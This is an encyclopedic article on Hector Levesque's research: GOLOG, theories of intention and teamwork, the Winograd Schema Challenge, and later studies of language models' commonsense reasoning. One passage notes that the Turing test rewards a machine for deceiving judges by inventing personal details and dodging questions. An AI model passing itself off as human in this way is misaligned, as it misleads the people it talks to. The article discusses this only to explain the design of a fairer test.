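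If the programmer adds a condition at the end that the elevator may travel at most seven floors, the sequence above fails because it covers eight (one down, two up, five down). The interpreter then goes back to its first choice, picks floor 5 instead, and finds a route of six floors.

Such searches are GOLOG's main difficulty. An elevator can answer ten waiting calls in 3,628,800 different orders, and the original interpreter had to find a complete sequence before the elevator made its first move. It also needed a complete description of the initial situation, because the prototype ran in Prolog, which treats whatever it cannot prove as false. The interpreter did not account for buttons pressed during the ride.

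Later versions addressed these problems separately. ConGolog, presented by De Giacomo and colleagues, runs several programs side by side with priorities and interrupts, so an elevator can stop serving calls when an alarm sounds. IndiGolog carries out actions as it goes, takes in sensor readings, and searches ahead only in the parts of the program that the programmer marks. Limiting the search saves computation, but the robot may take an early step that it cannot undo and reach a dead end. Lespérance lists other implementations on his home page. Levesque's Ergo handles some incomplete knowledge and probabilities and can control a LEGO robot, and ReadyLog, from Lakemeyer's university in Aachen, can choose among actions by their expected value.

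### Intention as choice with commitment

A GOLOG program contains the steps a robot should take, but the robot also has to decide when to keep trying and when to give up. Levesque had worked on this question in the late 1980s with Philip Cohen of SRI International, a research institute in California. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque looked for principles that govern the balance among an agent's beliefs, goals, actions and intentions.

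They started from the philosopher Michael Bratman's argument that intentions affect an agent in three ways that mere desires do not. An agent with an intention has to work out how to carry it out, rules out other intentions that conflict with it, and checks whether its attempts succeed, trying again if they fail. Cohen and Levesque set out to derive these properties from two simpler notions, belief and goal, together with a rule about when an agent may drop a goal.

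Their central definition is that of a persistent goal. In the version that Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, used, an agent has p as a persistent goal, for a reason q, when three conditions hold:

- The agent believes that p is false now.
- It wants p to be true at some point.
- It continues to want this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

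Suppose a robot has the persistent goal of getting a library book onto Ann's desk because Ann wants to read it (the reason q). It may drop the goal if it believes that the book is on her desk, that the only copy has burned, or that Ann no longer wants it. It may not drop the goal just because the library door is locked, so it has to wait or find another way in. Without q, the robot would be what Cohen and Levesque called fanatically committed, and would keep trying to deliver the book even after Ann stopped wanting it.

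An agent intends an action if it has the persistent goal of having done the action while believing throughout that it was doing it. The belief condition excludes accidents, so a robot that intends to ring a doorbell and then accidentally backs into the button has not carried out its intention, even though the bell rang.

The definition also has to separate what an agent intends from what it merely expects. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may believe it will hurt, but she does not intend the pain. According to Cohen and Levesque, the pain is not a persistent goal, because she would drop it at once if she learned of a painless method, even if she had neither felt the pain nor come to think it impossible.

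Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, replied that this works only if the patient's belief can change. If she always believes that fillings hurt, then under the definition she intends the pain. They also objected that Cohen and Levesque's agents must adopt as a goal whatever they believe is inevitable, such as the sunrise.

In Rao and Georgeff's own theory, intention is a basic attitude alongside belief and desire (the initials give "BDI"), and they do not define it in terms of the other two. Time branches into the different courses that an agent could choose. The patient's goals may include a future without pain even if she believes in no such future, so she can intend the filling alone. Rao and Georgeff put the rules for giving up an intention into separate axioms, which a designer can exchange:

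- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved it.
- A single-minded agent also gives up when it no longer believes that success is possible.
- An open-minded agent gives up when the intention is no longer among its goals.

Rao and Georgeff's theory, which takes intention as basic, is more flexible and handles side effects better. But it does not explain what an intention consists of, which Cohen and Levesque had set out to do. Rao and Georgeff's agents still intend whatever follows logically from their intentions, and the theory does not cover how an agent forms an intention.

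Munindar Singh criticised the theory on other grounds in 1992. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) sets out three of his objections, the first of which concerns a theorem linking persistent goals to success. Cohen and Levesque assumed that no agent keeps a goal forever. Suppose a gardener has the persistent goal that it rain, never comes to believe that rain is impossible, and is never wrong when he believes that it is raining. He must eventually drop the goal, and he may do so only when he believes that it is raining, so at some point it rains, even if he does nothing to bring this about. In his later chapter *Intentions*, Singh called this "a major weakness in any theory of intentions" and argued that success also requires the agent to know how to reach the goal and to act on that knowledge.

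Singh's second objection was that, under the theory, an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. Someone who has just knocked on a door believes he has just knocked, so "having just knocked" cannot be his persistent goal. His third objection was that an agent with two intentions has to know in advance exactly how it will interleave the steps of both.

Creel and colleagues thought the theory could survive these objections with some changes. They added the assumption that an agent does not put off acting forever, which answers the objection about the gardener and the rain. They also tied each intended action to an outcome. A lumberjack can then intend every stroke of the axe, because each stroke is meant to make a deeper cut than the last. They distinguished weak intentions, which don't need a finished plan, from strong ones, which do. These changes keep the core definition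 of a persistent goal, but Creel and colleagues admit that part of the side-effect problem remains, as does the problem of logical omniscience.

### Acting together

Cohen and Levesque extended the theory to groups. They observed in *Teamwork* (1991) that drivers in ordinary traffic, unlike drivers in a convoy, are not a team, even though they coordinate their actions by following the rules of the road. Levesque and colleagues asked what makes the difference, using the example of driver A leading driver B until B recognises the way home.

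It is not enough that each driver intends to do his part and that both know this. If A realises he does not know where B lives, he has to give up his intention, and nothing stops him from speeding away. Even two considerate drivers can fail. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this misunderstanding and be afraid to stop.

The problem cannot be repaired in the obvious way, by treating the team as a single agent and replacing belief with mutual belief in the definition of a persistent goal. Mutual belief means that both members believe something, both believe that both believe it, and so on. If one member privately discovers that the goal is impossible, he must give it up, but the team does not yet share his belief, so the definition requires the joint goal to continue.

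Levesque and colleagues therefore required less of each member. In a joint persistent goal, the partners mutually believe that p is false and that both want it to become true. Until they mutually believe that p is true, impossible or no longer needed, each can count on the other to keep wanting p unless he privately finds out that it is true or impossible. In that case, he can be counted on to want to make this mutually known. When B recognises his street, he still has to let A know, for instance by flashing his lights, rather than just turn off.

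The theory thus predicts when team members will communicate. It also explains the many small signals in conversation, such as "OK" and "uh-huh", and the concrete deliverables in contracts, since a contractor has to show the client that the work is done. Levesque and colleagues proved that a joint commitment implies an individual commitment by each partner. They assumed for simplicity that the partners can always reach mutual belief eventually, which is not true of robots that lose radio contact.

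Engineers took up these ideas. According to Creel and colleagues, Nicholas Jennings's work on industrial robotics and Milind Tambe's STEAM, a system for teams of software agents, were partly based on the theory. In 2006 the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS) gave its first Influential Paper Award to "Intention is choice with commitment" and a 1983 paper on negotiation by Randall Davis and Reid Smith. IFAAMAS's list of winners, *The Influential Paper Award*, also includes Rao and Georgeff's paper in 2007 and Tambe's paper on teamwork in 2012.

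### Teaching, service and honours

Levesque's doctoral students included Lakemeyer, Bart Selman and Yves Lespérance, who all continued to publish with him. Most of his graduate students went on to posts at universities or research laboratories, according to *Hector Levesque*, a profile by CS-CAN, the Canadian computer science association. In 2004 he and Brachman published a textbook for graduate students, and his home page has slides for a course based on it. He published an undergraduate textbook, *Thinking as Computation*, in 2012.

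He helped found the International Conference on Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning (KR), and Rao and Georgeff presented their rival theory at its second meeting. He also sat on the executive council of the AAAI, chaired the IJCAI conference in 2001 and was president of IJCAI's board of trustees from 2001 to 2003.

Levesque was a founding fellow of the AAAI and held a Steacie Fellowship from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council in 1990–91. The Royal Society of Canada elected him in 2006, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science did so in 2011. In 2012 he received the Lifetime Achievement Award of the Canadian AI association, as CAIAC's *Dr. Hector Levesque* records.

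## The 2013 award lecture, retirement and his views on common sense

In 2013, a year before he retired, Levesque received the IJCAI Award for Research Excellence, which honours a whole programme of research. IJCAI cited his work in knowledge representation and reasoning, "including cognitive robotics, theories of belief, and tractable reasoning". Earlier winners included John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, and Levesque's Toronto colleagues Ray Reiter and Geoffrey Hinton. Levesque had also won IJCAI's Computers and Thought Award, for young scientists, in 1985. He was the first person to hold both, since none of the thirteen earlier winners of the research excellence award appears on IJCAI's list of Computers and Thought winners.

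### The argument of "On Our Best Behaviour"

Levesque used his award lecture to ask what AI research should count as success. The argument of Levesque (2014), in *On Our Best Behaviour*, the published version, runs as follows:

1. The science of AI studies intelligent behaviour and tries to explain it in computational terms.
2. A program can often produce a good semblance of such behaviour with cheap tricks that seem to have little to do with intelligence.
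3. This might suggest that intelligence is itself only a bag of tricks, or that some philosophers are right and behaviour is too weak a basis for understanding intelligence. Levesque thought both conclusions wrong.
4. The science should therefore study the behaviour itself, what it depends on and how a system can achieve it, and should not settle for a semblance.

One of his examples was whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Most people have never considered this, but they can work out that a crocodile's legs are too short for it to jump the hedges. A program could also answer "no" by searching for any mention of a crocodile in a steeplechase, finding none, and assuming that what it cannot find is false. The answer is right, but it does not depend on anything about crocodiles or hedges, and the same trick would give the wrong answer for a gazelle.

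The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book without understanding a word. He concluded that correct behaviour does not prove understanding. Levesque replied in 2009 that such a rule book probably could not exist, because a system that produced such complex behaviour without understanding would be too large to fit in the universe. If so, behaviour is good evidence of understanding, provided the test is too hard to pass with tricks.

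Levesque named two hurdles for systems that answer such questions by using what they know. The first is that people learn much of what they know through language, but seem to need a lot of knowledge before they can understand language. The second is that even a child's knowledge involves causes, uncertainty, other people's beliefs and what would have happened otherwise, and reasoning symbolically with all of this seems to take too much computation. The second hurdle is the tradeoff he and Brachman described in the 1980s, applied to common sense.

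### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Levesque had already designed a test that was meant to defeat tricks. He presented it in 2011, and Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), gave the full account. They named it after Terry Winograd, the first winner of the Computers and Thought Award, who had used a sentence of this kind in his doctoral thesis. Each Winograd schema consists of two nearly identical sentences, in which changing a word or two reverses what a pronoun refers to. The best-known pair is:

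- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The test-taker sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and must say what is too big or too small. A program that always picks the first noun, or uses any other clue that the two sentences share, would get one right and the other wrong, so it would average 50%, while people should score close to 100%.

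Levesque and colleagues also excluded pairs that a program could solve from word associations. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails as a test item because pills cannot be pregnant, so a program can ignore the rest of the sentence. A sentence about a racing car passing a school bus because "it was going so fast" also fails. "Racing car" and "fast" often occur together, so a delivery truck is a better choice.

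They preferred this format to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, because that test rewards deception. The machine has to invent personal details, such as its height and parents, and it can dodge hard questions with jokes. It can't evade the question in a Winograd schema, and its answer can be graded without a judge.

They considered the strongest claim, that anything that passes is almost certainly thinking in the full human sense, but settled for a weaker one, that it is almost certainly doing something we would say shows thinking in people. They expected a successful system to need commonsense knowledge of space, time, emotions and social life, and they thought the most likely route was to represent that knowledge explicitly. But the rules did not require explicit representation, and they were willing to accept statistical methods if those worked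 better.

Several researchers doubted early on that the test would measure what it was meant to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) quotes an email from February 2011 in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that clever engineers would solve this narrow problem without addressing the problem of understanding. Eduard Hovy, a language researcher, thought that a smart graduate student could solve it with the right resources.

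Good schemas were also hard to write. Davis wrote about three an hour, and many promising sentences had no natural-sounding counterpart. The public collection never grew beyond a few hundred sentences. Other researchers later found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences in a standard set.

The challenge was held as a contest only once, on 11 July 2016, at the IJCAI conference. The first round used 60 ambiguous pronouns from books and other existing texts, which were easier to collect than schemas. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a web page by the organisers Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, lists four contestants and a best score of 58%. No contestant scored high enough to reach the second round, which was to use Winograd schemas.

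Three years later language models, neural networks that learn to predict words from very large amounts of text, largely solved the problem. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% on the standard set by training such a model further on pronoun problems. Kocijan was then a graduate student, as Hovy had foreseen. In November Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1%, compared with around 95% for people, with the help of WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems that crowd workers had written.

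Kocijan then wrote a retrospective on the defunct challenge with Davis, Morgenstern and two others, but not Levesque. The five concluded that the test had been easy for people and easy to grade, as intended, but had not adequately measured common sense. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites a 2020 finding that models were also not robust when researchers changed the tense or gender in a schema or replaced a word with a synonym.

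### What the models' success refutes

The scores show that two predictions from 2012 were wrong. Levesque and colleagues had thought that access to a large body of English text would probably not help much, and that explicit knowledge was the most likely route. The models that succeeded learned from text and had no knowledge base. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that a computer need not solve a problem the way people seem to. Language models also at least partly avoided both hurdles described in the lecture, since they learn from text without a prior store of knowledge and do not reason in a formal logic.

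The lecture's main argument still holds, because it already allows that tricks can produce convincing answers. But if this defence is used against every success, no evidence could ever count against Levesque. His crocodile example suggests a fairer test of changing the fact that matters and seeing whether the answer changes with it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Model Says Walk* with a question that had spread on social media: should I walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. But a model that answers "drive" may simply favour driving. One can check this by asking whether to walk or drive there to buy a gift card, when the right answer is "walk".

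Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions on this pattern. In one version, an unstated obstacle rules out the tempting option. In the other, a small edit removes the obstacle, such as changing "couch" to "lamp" so that the object is light enough to carry. They measured how often a model chose the cautious option, such as driving, with the obstacle (p_A) and without it (p_R). The difference, S = p_A − p_R, is 1 for a model that always responds to the obstacle and 0 for a model that ignores it, including one that is always cautious.

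| | Cautious with obstacle (p_A) | Cautious without obstacle (p_R) | Difference (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would have a perfect score on a test that asked only the first kind of question, but it was needlessly cautious in 18% of the others. Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly more selective. The human figure somewhat overstates the raters' selectivity, because Li and colleagues chose the questions using the same ratings.

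They also examined seven models whose internal probabilities are accessible, varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that treated the need to bring the car as decisive would prefer driving by about the same margin at every distance. Instead, all seven shifted from walking towards driving as the distance grew, much as they did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the car wash only added a constant amount to their preference for driving. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that answered the original question correctly, had little preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. Its correct answer, like the "no" to the crocodile question, was therefore not evidence of the reasoning the question was meant to test.

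Porada (2025) reports other evidence of fragility in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*. Language models could rate "a person breathing" as highly plausible but not "a dentist breathing". That experiment first appeared in 2021 and used models of that period, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Comparisons with people can also be biased against the models. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examined one study in which models seemed to understand simple statements less well than people, and argued that the study had overestimated the people and underestimated the models.

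Newer models do better still. People averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions about space, time and social situations. Claude Fable scored 81.9%, just short of that, and its successor Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% by September 2026, according to Tabbit (2026), a site that tracks benchmark results. The human average comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each, so Fable 5.1 and humans are best regarded as level.

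Levesque's testing method has held up better than his expectation about which technology would pass. Paired questions reveal errors that don't show up in an ordinary score, but at least one model without a hand-built knowledge base now does about as well on them as people do.

### Retirement and the Newell Award

Levesque retired in July 2014 and became professor emeritus. The University of Toronto's *Short Biography of Hector Levesque*, which he evidently wrote himself, sums up his life as "a brief stint as a toddler", about thirty years as a student and another thirty on the faculty.

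He continued to publish. In 2019 he produced a project book, *Programming Cognitive Robots*, and a paper with Lakemeyer on limited belief, the subject of his work in 1984. He and Brachman published "Toward a New Science of Common Sense" in 2022.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the AAAI gave him the 2020 Allen Newell Award, which he received in 2021, so sources differ on the year. The citation, as printed in the University of Toronto's *Hector Levesque recognized by ACM for contributions to knowledge representation and reasoning*, credits him and his collaborators with contributions to robotics, multi-agent systems, theoretical computer science, databases, philosophy and cognitive psychology. It lists the semantic web and automated verification among the applications this work inspired.

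### Two books for general readers

*Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017) presented the lecture's argument to a wider audience. Levesque contrasts systems that learn behaviour from large amounts of data with the older programme of giving a machine knowledge that it can apply to new situations. Training data cover what usually happens, but a driver may encounter something unusual, such as a washed-out bridge. He warns that we should worry when systems without common sense make decisions that require it.

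He and Brachman developed this warning in *Machines like Us* (2022). They define common sense as the ability to use ordinary knowledge from experience to achieve ordinary practical goals. In their opening example, a self-driving car on its way to collect groceries stops at a traffic light stuck on red. The car drives better than its owner, but it waits indefinitely, while a person would soon realise the light is broken and find a way around the problem. Brachman and Levesque argue that we can trust an autonomous system only if it has reasons for what it does and can take advice, and that both depend on common sense. They conclude that nobody should release autonomous systems that lack common sense.

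Evidence from 2026 supports the caution better than it supports the rule. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, still failed in about one in three attempts on structured benchmarks. That failure rate is a good reason to supervise them, but it measures reliability rather than common sense, since an agent can also fail because of a misplaced click. The figure also describes progress during 2025, and agents have improved since.

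*DrivingBench*, by Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, describes a test closer to the book's own example. General-purpose language models drove a real Toyota around a course of traffic cones, with a person ready to brake. Each model had up to three attempts and could learn from the earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra covered 49% of the course on its first attempt and finished it on the second, in a little over five minutes. Claude Fable 5.1 covered 9%, 10% and 45% on its three attempts. Neither result would justify letting the car drive unsupervised. However, a cone course mainly tests steering and has nothing like the broken traffic light.

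The rule is hard to apply because it requires a test for common sense, and the Winograd schemas turned out not to be one. A regulator could more easily require low failure rates and human supervision in the conditions where a system will operate. Brachman and Levesque would probably find this insufficient, because they are concerned about conditions that nobody thought to test.

Levesque's main public statements on the risks of AI are his warnings of 2017 and 2022, both made before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He appears to have published no assessment of large language models since then, and it is unclear from his earlier books what he would think of systems that now match people on many commonsense questions. On a page of his website titled *Sending email to Hector Levesque*, he says that he is "very retired" and is leaving it to the next generation to talk to the press and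 write survey articles.
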